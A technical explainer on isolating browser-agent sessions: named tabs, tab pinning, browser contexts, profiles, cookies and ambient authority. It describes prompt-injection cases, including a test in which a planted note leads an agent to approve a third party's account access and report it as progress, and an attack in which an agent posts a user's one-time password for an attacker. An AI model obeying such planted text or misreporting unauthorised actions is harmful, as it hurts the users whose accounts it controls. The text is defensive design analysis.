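# Session isolation and sandboxing for long-running browser agents with several named tabs

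## Browser agents and the data a browser keeps

A browser agent is an AI model together with software that lets the model read web pages and click, type and navigate in a browser. Some browser agents are complete browsers with an assistant in a side panel, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas or Perplexity's Comet. Others are toolkits that let a programmer or another AI agent send commands to an ordinary copy of Chrome. The longer jobs run for hours or days in several tabs, often on sites where the user is already logged in.

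Session isolation means keeping one task's stored data and logins out of reach of another. Sandboxing means restricting what a program can touch, so that a mistake or an attack does limited damage. Both ideas predate browser agents, and browsers have kept websites apart since the 1990s. Browser agents make separation harder because a single model reads all the tabs, with the user's logins in place. How well a separation works depends on parts of the browser that most users never think about.

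### One step of an agent's work

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes the loop that every browser agent runs. At each step, the software turns the current page into something the model can read, the model returns one or more actions, and the software carries them out in the browser and captures the page again. The user gives the instruction once, at the start.

The cheapest thing to give the model is a snapshot, a text outline of the page's headings, links, buttons and input fields. The command-line tool agent-browser prints one line per element and gives each element a short label, called an element reference. For the test page example.com the output is:

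```
- heading "Example Domain" [ref=e1]
- link "More information..." [ref=e2]
```

The model outputs `click @e2` to follow the link. A snapshot uses about 200 to 400 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), compared with 3,000 to 5,000 for the page's full structure, according to the tool's own figures.

A reference points to an element on the page as it was when the software took the snapshot, and the page may change afterward. Playwright, whose *Coding agents* guide documents a similar command-line tool, advises taking a new snapshot after every navigation because the old references no longer work. According to agent-browser's *Changelog* (2026), elements that survive a change within the same page have kept their references since September. In October the developers fixed a more serious problem by making the tool return an error when an outdated reference could match several elements.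 Previously, the tool might have picked a different element, so an agent could have pressed "Send" when the model chose "Save draft", even without an attacker.

An agent can instead use a screenshot, but the model then has to estimate where a button sits in the image. According to Playwright, this is slower, more expensive and less exact than using a reference. Some content exists only as a picture, though. Since November, agent-browser has shipped with instructions to take a screenshot only on request or for content that the page's structure cannot represent.

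After the model picks an action, the software has to make the browser perform it. In Chrome and related browsers, it usually does this through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface behind Chrome's own developer tools. Chrome's documentation describes a set of commands and events, grouped by area and written as JSON, a plain-text data format. For example, `Page.captureScreenshot` returns a picture of the page. `Input.dispatchMouseEvent`, listed in the protocol reference that React Native hosts, sends a mouse button press or release to the page. The software can therefore carry out `click @e2` by sending two messages, a press and a release at the link's position.

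Chrome's debugging interface gives programs broad access to the browser because debugging requires it. A program that connects to the debugging port can request a list of open pages, with a title, web address and connection address for each. The list has no field for which task a page belongs to.

A click also has no fixed meaning. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same click command may open an email or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. The action becomes clear when the browser sends an HTTP request, the message that asks a site's server for a page or a change. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, one particular request adds a new access key to the user's account, whichever buttons and menus led to it. Some of the defences in later sections therefore inspect requests and ignore clicks.

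The user's instructions, the page contents and the agent's actions so far make up the interaction history, which is available to the model while it works. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, note that data from one page can therefore remain available after the agent has moved to another. Closing a tab doesn't, by itself, remove the page's text from the history.

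### Why the browser stays open between commands

A command-line tool normally starts, does one thing and exits. If the browser exited with it, each command would start with a blank window, and any half-filled form would be lost, probably along with the login. Command-line browser tools avoid this with a daemon, a background process that keeps running between commands. In agent-browser, the daemon starts automatically, accepts commands and manages Chrome through the DevTools Protocol. Playwright also uses a daemon, partly for speed, since no command has to wait for a browser to start. The daemon also lets an agent return to a named tab, one with a fixed label, hours after last using it.

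A Playwright browser without a visible window shuts down after an hour without commands, and its cookies are lost because Playwright keeps them only in memory by default. Cloudflare, which runs remote browsers for agents, preserves tabs, cookies and logins between an agent's actions, but by default it closes a browser that has been idle for 10 minutes. Under either default, an agent that stops work in the evening would lose its browser before morning. A job that lasts a week needs either a longer limit or a profile that stores its data on disk (covered in a later section), and both options leave the logins usable overnight.

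Long runs can also fail when the daemon carries out a command but its reply gets lost. Until mid-October 2026, agent-browser could respond by sending the command again, which could result in a second payment if the command was a click on "Pay". It now reports the outcome as unknown so that the agent can check the page before retrying.

### Origins and the same-origin policy

A browser that stays open for days collects data from many sites and needs a rule for keeping that data apart. The rule separates data by origin, which is the combination of scheme, host name and port in a web address. Comparing the page `https://billing.example/invoices` with three others shows how this works.

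- `https://billing.example/settings` has the same origin. The part after the host name doesn't count.
- `http://billing.example/invoices` has a different origin, because the scheme is http and not https.
- `https://billing.example:8443/invoices` has a different origin too, because it names port 8443 where the first address uses the default, 443.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin from reading another origin's data. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the standard example of a user who has a malicious site open in one tab and a bank in the next. The policy keeps the malicious site from reading or changing the bank's page or its cookies. According to *Loading web pages*, a chapter of WHATWG's HTML standard, pages that share an origin are treated as trusting each other and having the same authority, while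 pages from different origins are treated as potentially hostile. The policy therefore provides no protection between pages of the same origin, such as two tabs open on the same webmail site for unrelated jobs.

The policy also restricts reading much more than sending. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* page explains that one origin can generally send information to another but not receive information from it. A ban on sending would have made hyperlinks impossible. So a page on an unrelated site can make the browser submit a form to the billing site, even though it cannot read the reply.

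The same-origin policy applies to scripts. Wang and colleagues note that a person who copies a figure from one tab and pastes it into another does not violate the policy, because the person has authorised the transfer. An agent that reads one site and types into another also gets past the browser's check, so Hossen describes the agent as a channel between origins that the browser otherwise separates.

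### What sites store in the browser

Site data is whatever a browser stores for sites. The table lists the main kinds and which tabs share each one when a user opens a site directly. The web storage details come from MDN's *Web Storage API* page, and those in the last three rows come from Chrome's *Storage Partitioning* guide.

| Kind of site data | What it holds | Which tabs share it |
|---|---|---|
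| Cookies | Short strings that the browser returns to a server with later requests; often the login | All tabs, for the hosts the cookie covers |
| Local storage | Named values that a page's scripts save; they survive a restart | All tabs of one origin |
| `sessionStorage` | Named values that disappear when the tab closes | One tab, one origin |
| IndexedDB | Larger collections of data | All tabs of one origin |
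| Cache storage | Saved copies of pages and files | All tabs of one origin |
| Service workers | Background scripts that a site registers and that can talk to its open pages | All tabs of one origin |

Only `sessionStorage` is separate for each tab. Two ordinary tabs on the same site share cookies and local storage. Since version 115, Chrome has given a frame from one site a separate store in each site that embeds it, which protects users from cross-site tracking but doesn't isolate ordinary tabs on the same site from each other.

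Browsers isolate cookies less strictly than the other data they keep. Bingler, West and Wilander (2025) warn in *Cookies*, the revised cookie specification, that cookies provide no isolation by port or by scheme. The pages on ports 443 and 8443 in the comparison above have different origins, so a script on one cannot read the other, but the browser will send the same cookie to both.

### How an agent's click becomes the user's

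Suppose the user types a password into the billing site on Monday morning. The server checks it and adds one line to its reply, here with the sample value that Bingler and colleagues use:

```
Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42
```

The browser stores the string. On Wednesday the agent clicks "Approve" under an invoice, and the browser sends something like this:

```
POST /invoices/118/approve
Host: billing.example
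Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42
```

The server looks up the identifier, finds the user's account and approves the invoice. These lines would be the same if the user had clicked. The model doesn't need the password or need to read the cookie, because the browser attaches it. The specification suggests two weeks as a reasonable lifetime for the identifier, so one login could cover a week's work.

A logged-in browser has what security engineers call ambient authority, the power to act without a grant for the particular action. Bingler and colleagues trace the security problem to the fact that the web address identifies what to act on, while the cookie supplies the permission. The two can come from different parties, so a hostile page can supply the address and the browser will supply the cookie. Sites have long defended themselves against this kind of forged request by checking that it came from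 their own form. Hossen observes that this check doesn't stop a misled agent, because the agent opens and submits the site's own form.

The classic example predates the web. A compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to a billing file, and it let users name its output file. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, using its own permission rather than the user's. The computer scientist Norm Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

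### Prompt injection

A browser agent's model receives the user's task and the contents of web pages through the same channel, as text, and it cannot reliably tell which text has the user's authority. Prompt injection is text in a page or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. An attacker only has to write somewhere the agent will read, and needs no malware or stolen password. Wang and colleagues distinguish attackers who own the whole page from those who can only post on it, for instance by commenting on someone else's article.

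Hossen tested an attack on a task close to ordinary office work. The user asks for a summary of a page about exporting billing data, and a short note on that page describes approving an access request as an unfinished step in the workflow. The agent follows a link to a different origin, approves a third party's access to the user's account, and reports the approval as progress. Across this scenario and a similar one about where a service should send billing events, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 undefended attack runs and in none of the 92 runs where harmless text replaced the note. These rates are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in general, because the tests used a simulated service and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, that are no longer the strongest available. They do show that an attacker may need to write only a short note when the user is already logged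 in.

### Three tabs for a week

The following sections use the example of a small company that gives a browser agent a week of purchasing work. The agent keeps three named tabs.

- "mail" holds the user's webmail, with the user logged in.
- "suppliers" visits public catalogues, forums and review pages, where strangers can write.
- "billing" is the company's invoicing site, again with the user logged in. From there the agent can approve invoices and change the account that a payment goes to.

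The most obvious danger is a comment planted on a page in the "suppliers" tab. Anyone who has the user's email address can also put text into "mail", so that tab combines private data with text from outsiders. An invoice may bring a supplier's text into "billing".

Each kind of separation may limit what the agent can read, what it can change, or both. An agent may be able to read the open pages, the site data and whatever is still in the interaction history, and to make changes through any request that the browser will send with a login attached. If the billing site offers a view-only account, an agent that uses it can't approve anything but can still copy every invoice. Read access can also let an agent make changes, because mailboxes receive one-time passwords and password-reset links. Hossen cites a disclosed attack on a shipped browser in which the agent fetched a one-time password from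 the user's mailbox and posted it where the attacker could see it.

If all three tabs share one ordinary browser with no further separation, the agent can read the mail, the public pages and the invoices, send messages in the user's name, and pay bills from the company's account. Its interaction history contains all of this alongside the text that strangers left in "suppliers".

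## Named tabs and workspaces

A named tab has a fixed label that determines which page a command reaches. The label doesn't limit which accounts the agent can use, because the browser chooses cookies by the address of each request, not by the tab's label. In the purchasing example, the labels "mail", "suppliers" and "billing" help the agent avoid typing a product search into an invoice, but the agent can still open the billing site in any of the three tabs.

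Some tools also give each agent a workspace, a group of tabs that other agents are supposed to leave alone. Two workspaces may still share the same logins, so the separation may be weaker than it sounds.

### From a label to a page

Chrome's debugging interface gives every page a target identifier, a string that programs use to address that page. Tab names exist only in the agent's software, which records the identifier for each name. That record can go out of date, for instance when the user closes a tab by hand. The design notes for a planned tool called tap, published on the Go documentation site pkg.go.dev, therefore say that every command must compare the record with the open tabs. The tool ignores unnamed tabs and marks a missing named tab as stale until someone recreates or removes it.

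An agent needs page names so that it can return to the same page from separate scripts, as the command-line tool dev-browser shows. According to skills.sh's *dev-browser* page, the agent writes small scripts that each do one thing, such as a click, and checks the result before writing the next. The page stays open after a script ends, so a later script can retrieve it by name with a half-filled form still intact.

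By default, dev-browser starts its own copy of Chromium. It can also connect through an extension to the user's existing Chrome, with the user's logins. A page named "billing" works the same way in both modes, but the agent may find only a login form there in the separate Chromium, while in the user's Chrome it may be able to pay invoices. The tool runs its scripts in a sandbox, but when it is connected to the user's Chrome, those scripts can still act through the user's logged-in accounts.

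In agent-browser, labels arrived in April 2026. According to agent-browser's *Commands* page, an agent assigns a label when it opens a tab and can use it in later commands:

```
agent-browser tab new --label billing https://billing.example
agent-browser tab billing
agent-browser snapshot
agent-browser click @e3
```

The second line switches to the tab, and the last two take a snapshot there and click an element from it. Each tab also gets a short identifier such as `t2`, which the tool never reuses within the same browser session (a browser that the tool keeps running under a name between commands). The tool rejects a plain `tab 2` because positions in the tab bar shift whenever a tab closes or a pop-up appears, so a number that referred to "suppliers" could now refer to "billing". The tool also returns an error if the agent tries to give two tabs the same label.

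A tab keeps its label when the page changes. If the agent opens a tab called "billing" and follows a link from an invoice to a supplier's website, the tab is still called "billing". The label records why the agent opened the tab, so anyone who wants to know which site the next click will act on has to check the address. A log full of commands to "billing" is therefore weak evidence that the agent stayed on the billing site.

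### What belongs to one tab and what all tabs share

The table shows which parts of an agent's working state stay with each tab in agent-browser when the tabs share a browser context (one store of site data).

| State | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Element references such as `@e3` | The tab in which the agent took the snapshot |
| Selected frame | The current tab |
| Earlier screenshots and snapshots used to detect changes | One tab |
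| `sessionStorage` | One tab and one origin |
| Local storage | All tabs of one origin |
| Cookies | All tabs, for the hosts each cookie covers |
| Extra headers from `set headers` | The browser session's tabs, on every site |
| Username and password from `set credentials` | Current and future tabs |

The order of commands matters, as the rows for references and frames show. An agent that wants to click something in "billing" first has to switch to that tab and take a snapshot, because a reference from "mail" doesn't identify anything in "billing".

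A frame is a page embedded in another page. The agent can select a frame so that its next commands apply only inside it, but it often doesn't need to, because agent-browser automatically includes the contents of frames in the snapshot. Its documentation gives the example of a card-number field and a "Pay" button inside a frame called "payment-frame". Payment forms like this often come from a different origin than the page around them. The model can therefore see text and controls from several origins in one named tab, even where the same-origin policy stops the pages' own scripts from reading each other.

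The last two rows of the table concern headers, extra lines that the browser sends with each request. Some sites accept a secret token in a header in place of a login cookie, and agent-browser's *Sessions* page describes two ways to supply one. The `--headers` option on an `open` command makes the browser send the header only to one origin. The `set headers` command applies to all domains, and since September new tabs have inherited its setting before loading their first page. If the user set the billing site's token with `set headers`, the agent would send it to every catalogue and forum it opened in "suppliers", and whoever runs one of those servers could read and use the token without any prompt injection. Supplying the token with `--headers` avoids this.

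In a job that lasts a week, a tab's name can also keep working after the page has lost its state. Browsers discard background tabs to save memory, and a discarded tab reloads when the agent returns to it, losing anything the agent typed but did not save. agent-browser adds `"revived": true` to its reply to signal the reload. An agent that ignores this field could submit a payment form that has gone back to its default values.

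An agent can lose its tab named "billing" and still be logged in to the billing site. After an hour without commands, agent-browser, like Playwright, by default closes any headless browser it started, along with the open tabs. If the user has turned on the `--restore` option, the tool saves cookies and local storage and loads them again later, so the agent may still be logged in.

### Agents that take each other's tabs

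An agent working alone in a browser usually ends up in the wrong tab through its own mistake, but when several agents share a browser, one can lose its page without doing anything wrong. A user of the code editor Cursor describes the simplest case in *Agents use the same browser tab, which creates a conflict*. One agent opens a page, and a second agent opens a different page in the same tab. The first agent notices the change and goes back to its page, the second does the same, and this can continue for a long time.

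In reply to a similar complaint, *Browser should be agent session-specific*, Cursor says that its parallel agents share one browser and calls this a known limitation. It suggests letting only one agent use the browser at a time. Telling an agent to open a new tab sometimes helps, but Cursor warns that this isn't fully reliable because the cause is architectural. Unlike a prompt instruction, which leaves the choice of tab to the model, a binding in the software applies even when the model forgets.

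A developer who publishes as leeguooooo tried two opposite rules for agents that share one real Chrome. In *Compare commits*, leeguooooo describes the first problem, which was that each agent's software made its own list of tabs when it connected. One agent's software couldn't reach a form that another agent had filled in, so nobody could finish it. To fix this, leeguooooo let each agent adopt tabs that others had opened.

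That created a worse problem. In June 2026, according to leeguooooo (2026), in *Commit Graph*, an agent was working on a W-8BEN, a US tax form, when another agent opened some tabs. The form's tab vanished from the first agent's list mid-task, and commands drifted onto the wrong page. Under the new rule, an agent controls only the tabs it created and any pop-ups that its own clicks open. The developer then ran five agents that kept opening and closing tabs and saw no commands drift between them. This was a single small test, but the fix addresses the cause directly. It also brings back the old problem, because a half-finished form once again belongs to an agent that may have stopped.

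Claudezilla, which lets several AI coding agents share one Firefox window with up to 12 tabs, enforces a similar rule with error messages. Its *Multi-Agent Coordination* page explains that every tab carries the identifier of the agent that created it. Another agent that tries to close or navigate the tab gets an `OWNERSHIP` error that names the owner. Claudezilla also checks ownership before an agent clicks, types, takes a screenshot or requests the page's text.

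Ownership needs a rule for agents that crash. According to its *Agent Identity & Multi-Agent Safety* page, Claudezilla treats an agent as dead after two minutes without a command and closes all its tabs. This stops dead agents from filling the 12 places. As described, the rule would also close the tabs of an agent that paused for three minutes while a person decided whether to approve an invoice. Closing the tabs wouldn't end any logged-in sessions.

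### Pinning a tab in agent-browser

Until August 2026, agent-browser had a version of the hijacking problem. Several browser sessions could attach to one running Chrome, and a newly opened tab could displace the one a session was using. After a reconnection, the software might select the first tab in the list. Version 0.34.0 fixed this by making each browser session remember its tab, and added a `--pin-tab` option that makes the link strict.

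Suppose one agent handles billing and another handles suppliers, both in a Chrome that accepts debugging connections on port 9222. The commands look like this:

```
agent-browser --session pay --cdp 9222 --pin-tab open https://billing.example
agent-browser --session shop --cdp 9222 --pin-tab open https://catalogue.example
```

Pinning then works as follows, according to agent-browser:

1. The software stores the target identifier of the tab that each browser session uses. The short identifiers such as `t2` start again when the background process restarts, while target identifiers stay the same as long as the tab exists.
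2. Later commands in "pay" go to the stored target, whichever tab the user or the other agent last looked at. If the background process restarts, it reattaches to the same tab.
3. If someone closes the billing tab, the next command in "pay" fails with the error `tab_gone`. The error contains the lost target identifier and sometimes the last address, from which the tool removes sensitive parts. Without the pin, the command could have gone to the catalogue tab.
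4. The agent recovers by opening a new tab or choosing one from the list of open tabs. The pin stays on for that browser session until a command turns it off with `--no-pin-tab`.
5. If "shop" tries to switch to the billing tab while "pay" is running, it gets the error `tab_locked`. An explicit `close` command in "pay" releases the tab.

Recovery restores only the connection. A new tab opened at the last address will probably still be logged in, but the agent loses the form it was filling in.

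For the first 11 weeks, the lock in the fifth step did not stop another browser session from taking a pinned tab by giving its target identifier. agent-browser fixed this on 26 October. A day later it fixed a fault on Windows that let a crashed background process keep holding a pinned tab, and another that let two browser sessions with the same name connect to each other's process. Anyone relying on pins to keep agents apart needs at least version 0.40.0.

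A browser session is linked to only one tab at a time, the active one. An agent that moves between tabs named "mail", "suppliers" and "billing" in a single session therefore can't rely on a pin to hold all three. It would need three browser sessions with one tab each.

The lock also works only if the other program uses agent-browser. A different automation tool connected to the same debugging port has the same control of the browser and can ignore the pins. The pins work well for keeping two cooperating agents out of each other's way, but they offer poor protection against hostile software on the same machine.

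### A locked tab doesn't lock the account

Even a pin that works perfectly protects only the page. In the example above, "shop" can't take the billing tab, but it can open a new tab and go to the billing site, where it will already be logged in. According to agent-browser, when several browser sessions share one Chrome, "only the tab selection separates them".

*CDP BrowserContext support for cookie-isolated parallel sessions*, a feature request to agent-browser's developers, describes three agents running in one Chrome, on a university's administration pages, Google's services and a networking company's site. This worked because the agents used different sites. Two agents with different accounts on the same site would have interfered with each other, because both tabs use the same cookies and the second login overwrites the first. An agent could then keep working in its own correctly named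 tab and make changes in the wrong account.

A feature request for agent-browser 0.23.0 proposes a `--context` option that would give each agent a separate browser context within the same Chrome, and estimates that creating one takes about 5 milliseconds. Releases up to version 0.42.0 in November added labels and pins, but the changelog lists no `--context` option. Users who want separate cookies can let each browser session start its own browser.

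An agent can also lose ownership of a tab that is still logged in. A user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex reports in *Chrome extension browser bridge can lose session ownership while tabs remain visible* that the agent's software sometimes failed to attach to a tab because the tab was "not part of" its browser session. The tab was still open in Chrome and logged in, and in a later turn the software could sometimes claim it again and continue. A failed ownership check like this blocks one route to the page but does not make the account any less accessible.

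Many users connect an agent to their own browser so that it can share their logins. The Chrome for Developers guide *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* recommends that users sign in themselves and then let the agent take over, since agents often fail at signing in. Chrome asks the user to allow the connection, and the agent then works with the user's existing login, for instance on an internal dashboard that a separate test browser couldn't reach.

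### Ego-Lite and its isolated Spaces

Ego-Lite is a Chromium-based browser designed for people and AI agents to use at the same time. Each agent gets a "Space" so that it doesn't interfere with the user's tabs. According to *ego browser*, citrolabs' instructions for agents using its browser, each agent works in its "own isolated space" while "reusing the user's login state". Since the login state is shared, "isolated" can refer only to tabs and windows.

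Later problems fit this reading. A press report in August 2026 described an agent that logged the user out elsewhere by clearing cookies. In November, the maker found in its own check that two Spaces shared a login. If two Spaces use the same cookie store, clearing a login cookie in one also clears it in the other.

A browser could instead copy the user's cookies into a separate store for each agent. The agent could then clear its copy without affecting the user's cookies. This would do little to protect the user's account, though, because the agent would still have a working login and could use it to approve an invoice, for example.

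Makers of such products also face pressure to let agents share logins. In manolito_nora's *Grok Bot* thread on Cursor's forum, a user complains that agents with separate browsers don't do this. After one agent had signed in to Google, a second agent on the same computer had to repeat the whole sign-in, including the second authentication step. The reply agrees that this is a fault, because a login made through one agent should be available to the others. The fault did help security, since the second agent couldn't reach the account until a person gave it access.

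A user can quickly test whether two workspaces share logins, whatever the product calls them. The user logs in to a site in one workspace with an unimportant account, then opens the same site in the other. If the account appears there too, the workspaces share logins.

### The same test with three tabs

In the purchasing example, suppose that all three tabs share one browser context.

1. In "billing", the agent clicks "Log out". The server ends the login and tells the browser to delete the cookie.
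2. The agent switches to "suppliers" and opens `https://billing.example/invoices` there. The browser has no login cookie to send, so the site shows its login page.
3. The user logs in again, this time in "suppliers". The server sets a new cookie.
4. The agent switches back to "billing" and reloads the page. The invoices appear, although nobody has typed a password in that tab since the logout.

The "mail" tab stays logged in throughout because the webmail site uses a different cookie. But if the agent ran `agent-browser cookies clear` in "suppliers", perhaps to get rid of an old shopping basket, it could also log the user out of the mail and billing sites, because the command takes no tab name.

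Logging out doesn't remove what is already on the screen. If the agent logs out of the billing site from the "suppliers" tab, an invoice open in the "billing" tab may remain readable until the page reloads or its scripts detect the change. The invoice may also still be in the model's interaction history.

After step 3, a comment planted on a supplier's page is dangerous even if the agent never returns to "billing", because the agent can follow an instruction in the comment to open the billing site in the tab it is already using. Blocking all commands to the "billing" tab during supplier research wouldn't stop this. The request to approve an invoice would come from "suppliers" and still carry the user's cookie. If "suppliers" had its own browser context and the user never logged in to the billing site there, the request would arrive without a login and the server would refuse it.

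## Browser contexts, profiles and named sessions

The two common ways to give a tab its own store of site data are browser contexts and profiles. A browser context is a separate store inside a running browser, like an incognito window. A profile is a directory on disk that holds a browser's site data, settings and extensions.

Command-line tools also keep browser sessions under names, but giving two sessions different names doesn't isolate them. What they share depends on the browsers and profiles they use.

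| | Browser context | Profile | Browser session |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it separates | Site data, including logins | Site data, history, saved passwords, settings and extensions | Whatever the browser or context behind the name separates |
| Survives a browser restart | No | Yes | Only if the tool saves its data |
| Browsers needed for three | One | Usually three | Three, or one if they share it |
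| Time to create | About 5 milliseconds | A full browser launch | A full launch, unless it attaches to a running browser |

*CDP BrowserContext support for cookie-isolated parallel sessions* estimates the delay at 5 milliseconds. Apify's *Creating multiple browser contexts* describes a browser that keeps its data on disk as only a bit slower to open. Neither delay matters much in a job that lasts a week. Memory use matters more, since three browsers need considerably more memory than one.

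### How a tool creates a browser context

Playwright is widely used for testing websites, and Playwright's *Isolation* explains that each test gets a new browser context so that a failure in one test can't affect the next. Testers could clean up after each test instead, but they might forget a step, and they can't remove some traces, such as the record of visited links. For the same reasons, if an agent browses catalogues all week, discarding its context every evening is more reliable than clearing cookies site by site.

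In Chrome, a tool creates a context through the DevTools Protocol. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, defines the commands. This exchange, with shortened identifiers, opens the billing site in a new context:

```
Target.createBrowserContext {}
  returns {"browserContextId": "C1"}
Target.createTarget {"url": "https://billing.example", "browserContextId": "C1"}
  returns {"targetId": "T7"}
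```

`createBrowserContext` makes an empty store, and `createTarget` opens a page that uses it. The tool then attaches to page `T7` and sends clicks and keystrokes as usual. Because the new context has no cookies, the billing site shows its login form even if the user is logged in elsewhere in the same Chrome.

The tool has to include the context's identifier whenever it opens a page this way, because the field is optional and a page opened without it goes to the browser's default context. In the user's own Chrome, the default context holds all the user's logins.

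`Target.disposeBrowserContext` deletes a context and closes its pages without running the scripts that normally warn about unsaved work. A tool can set `disposeOnDetach` to delete the context when the tool disconnects. This prevents forgotten logins from accumulating, but in a long job a dropped connection would log the agent out and discard unsaved work, such as a half-finished invoice.

Another setting, `originsWithUniversalNetworkAccess`, weakens the protection inside a context by giving a list of origins unlimited access to other origins. If a tool listed a catalogue's origin, the same-origin policy would no longer stop the catalogue's scripts from reading other sites' responses.

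Browser contexts also don't restrict the program that controls the browser. A program connected to the whole browser can list the contexts with `Target.getBrowserContexts` and the pages with `Target.getTargets`, then attach to any page it finds. If a planted comment misleads an agent that can send these commands, the agent can leave the "suppliers" context and act in the context where the user is logged in to the billing site.

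### Profile directories

A profile survives a restart because the browser keeps it on disk. wener.me's *Chrome Insight*, a set of technical notes, lists extensions, cookies, browsing history and saved logins as part of a Chrome profile. Separate profiles therefore isolate more than separate browser contexts do.

Chrome keeps its profiles inside a folder called the user data directory. In an example from Chromium's documentation, a user called Alice has a profile in a folder named `Default`, inside the user data directory `User Data`. A tool can start Chrome with a different user data directory by using the `--user-data-dir` option.

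The distinction matters because browsers don't allow several instances to use the same user data directory, according to Playwright's *docs*. *User Data Directory*, a documentation page from the browser-hosting company Browserless, gives the same rule. A person can have two Chrome profiles open at once because a single running Chrome serves both, but a tool that starts a separate browser for each agent needs a separate user data directory for each.

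agent-browser also lists service workers and the browser cache among the data a persistent profile stores, so a background script that a catalogue site registered on Monday may still be there on Friday. The same-origin policy still prevents the script from reading the billing site's data, but the catalogue site can recognise the agent all week.

### Named sessions in Playwright and agent-browser

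In Playwright's command-line tool, the `-s` option selects a browser session by name:

```
playwright-cli -s=suppliers open https://catalogue.example
playwright-cli -s=billing open https://billing.example --persistent
```

Playwright's *Sessions & Dashboard* explains that each browser session gets its own browser, with separate site data, history and tabs. The "suppliers" session keeps its data only in memory. The "billing" session uses the `--persistent` option, which saves its profile to disk in a directory that depends on the session's name and the workspace (the project folder the agent works in), so two sessions called "billing" in different workspaces have different profiles.

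The `playwright-cli list` command shows either a profile directory or `<in-memory>` for each session. Closing a persistent session leaves its profile on disk, so the user also has to run `delete-data` to remove saved logins.

Playwright's other tool for agents, Playwright MCP, is a server through which an AI model can call browser commands. According to Playwright's *Profile & State*, it names the profile directory after the browser and the workspace. Different projects therefore get separate profiles automatically, but two tasks in the same project share one by default, even if one handles invoices and the other reads forums.

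agent-browser uses `--session` for the name and `--profile` for the stored data. The `--profile` option has two forms that look alike:

```
agent-browser --session mail --profile Work open https://mail.example
agent-browser --session mail --profile ./work open https://mail.example
```

If given `Work`, the name of an existing Chrome profile, the tool makes a temporary copy of that profile. If given a path such as `./work`, it uses the directory itself, so the agent's changes remain for the next session.

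Neither form has any effect when the browser session attaches to a Chrome that is already running. The command still works, but the agent uses that Chrome's logins. The tool's detailed output lists the setting as "ignored", but someone who reads only the command would think the agent had its own profile.

### When two sessions inherit one profile path

A user can save a profile path in agent-browser's configuration file instead of typing it each time. On a Mac with Chrome 148, the saved path stopped a second named session from starting. Session "a" opened normally, but session "b" used the same path, and its Chrome exited at once because the first Chrome had locked the directory. The background process for "b" kept running, so the list of active sessions showed both.

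The error message was that Chrome had exited early, and it included a hint to try `--no-sandbox`. That option turns off Chrome's own sandbox, which limits the damage a hostile page can do to the computer. It doesn't release the lock, so an agent that followed the hint would have lost that protection and Chrome still wouldn't have started.

Giving each browser session its own path fixes the problem. Every agent-browser command applies the settings in the configuration file, so the agent must either repeat the new path on each command or set it once in an environment variable for that session.

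The crash at least reveals the shared setting. The *CDP BrowserContext support* request lists an earlier bug in which sessions with the same profile all connected to a single Chrome instance, where tabs piled up and pages timed out. The agents could then use the same logins, and the user might have noticed only that pages were slow.

### Copying a profile

A temporary copy avoids the lock and protects the original files, but it does much less to protect the user's accounts. Suppose the user is logged in to webmail in Chrome's default profile and starts an agent with `--profile Default`.

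1. agent-browser copies the profile to a temporary directory, including cookies, local storage and the state of extensions. It leaves out the caches to save time.
2. The tool starts another Chrome on the copy. The inbox opens without a login form, because the copied cookie contains the same identifier as the original.
3. The agent deletes an email. The browser sends the request with the cookie attached, and the mail server deletes the message from the account.
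4. The agent closes the browser, and the tool deletes the copy. The original profile is exactly as it was.
5. The user reloads the inbox in ordinary Chrome, and the email is gone.

agent-browser calls the copy a "read-only snapshot". This describes how the tool treats the original files. The agent has the same access to the mailbox as the user.

If the agent clicks "Log out", the server will usually end the login that both browsers share, so the user may be logged out too.

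Copying a profile still helps protect the user's bookmarks, settings and history from an agent's mistakes, but the copy usually contains far more than the task needs. An agent that only has to read mail also receives the logins for the billing site, the user's bank and anything else in the profile. The user can avoid this by creating an empty profile and logging in only to the mail site.

### Two sessions on one account

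Separate storage isolates only the data kept in the browser. The site's server stores messages, invoices, drafts and account settings, and shows them to any browser logged in to the account. Two agents logged in to the same account can therefore change the same invoice, even if they have separate browsers, profiles and cookies.

Text can also pass from one browser session to another through a shared account. Suppose a supplier-research agent and a mail agent use separate profiles but log in to the same mailbox. A comment planted on a supplier's page tricks the research agent into saving a draft that contains the attacker's instructions. The mail agent later reads those instructions in the draft, although it never visited the supplier's page.

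Changes to settings can be harder to notice. One session might change a supplier's bank account details, and another might pay that supplier's next invoice two days later. The agent in the second session would follow its instructions correctly but still send the money to the wrong account.

Different accounts help when the server gives them different permissions. Playwright's documentation includes an example with an administrator and an ordinary user in two contexts of one browser. The contexts keep their cookies separate, and the server controls what each account may do.

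To check whether two browser sessions access the same data, a user can save a harmless draft in one and look for it in the other. If the draft appears, changes and deletions made in one session will also affect the other.

### Downloads, saved forms, extensions and single sign-on

Some data doesn't belong to any one site, and contexts and profiles treat it differently.

A downloaded file is saved to the computer's disk, outside the browser's site data. A tool can give each browser session its own download folder, but programs under the same user account can normally read all the folders. If an agent can choose files to upload, it could attach an invoice downloaded in the "billing" session to a form in the "suppliers" session. Neither a browser context nor a profile prevents this. A user can check for this by downloading a harmless file in one session and trying to upload it from the other.

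Saved form data belongs to the profile, so a new profile starts without stored addresses, card numbers or passwords. A context inside the user's own Chrome might still have access to saved passwords, because Chrome's incognito windows can offer those from the ordinary profile even though their cookies are separate. An agent might therefore find the billing site logged out but the password field already filled in. Starting the context in a browser with an empty profile avoids the problem.

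Extensions also belong to the profile, and Chrome normally keeps them out of incognito windows unless the user allows them there. A new profile starts without the user's extensions, but Chrome can install them if the user signs in to Chrome itself and turns on sync.

Single sign-on, which lets one login open many sites, can defeat the separation between contexts. If the "mail" tab holds a Gmail inbox, its Google login may also open every site where the user chose "Sign in with Google". If the billing site is one of them, an agent in the mail context can log in to it with a click or two, even though that context had no billing cookie. Copying the profile also copies the Google login. On some company computers the operating system signs the browser in, so even an empty profile may be logged in.

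### BragJack and extensions in a shared profile

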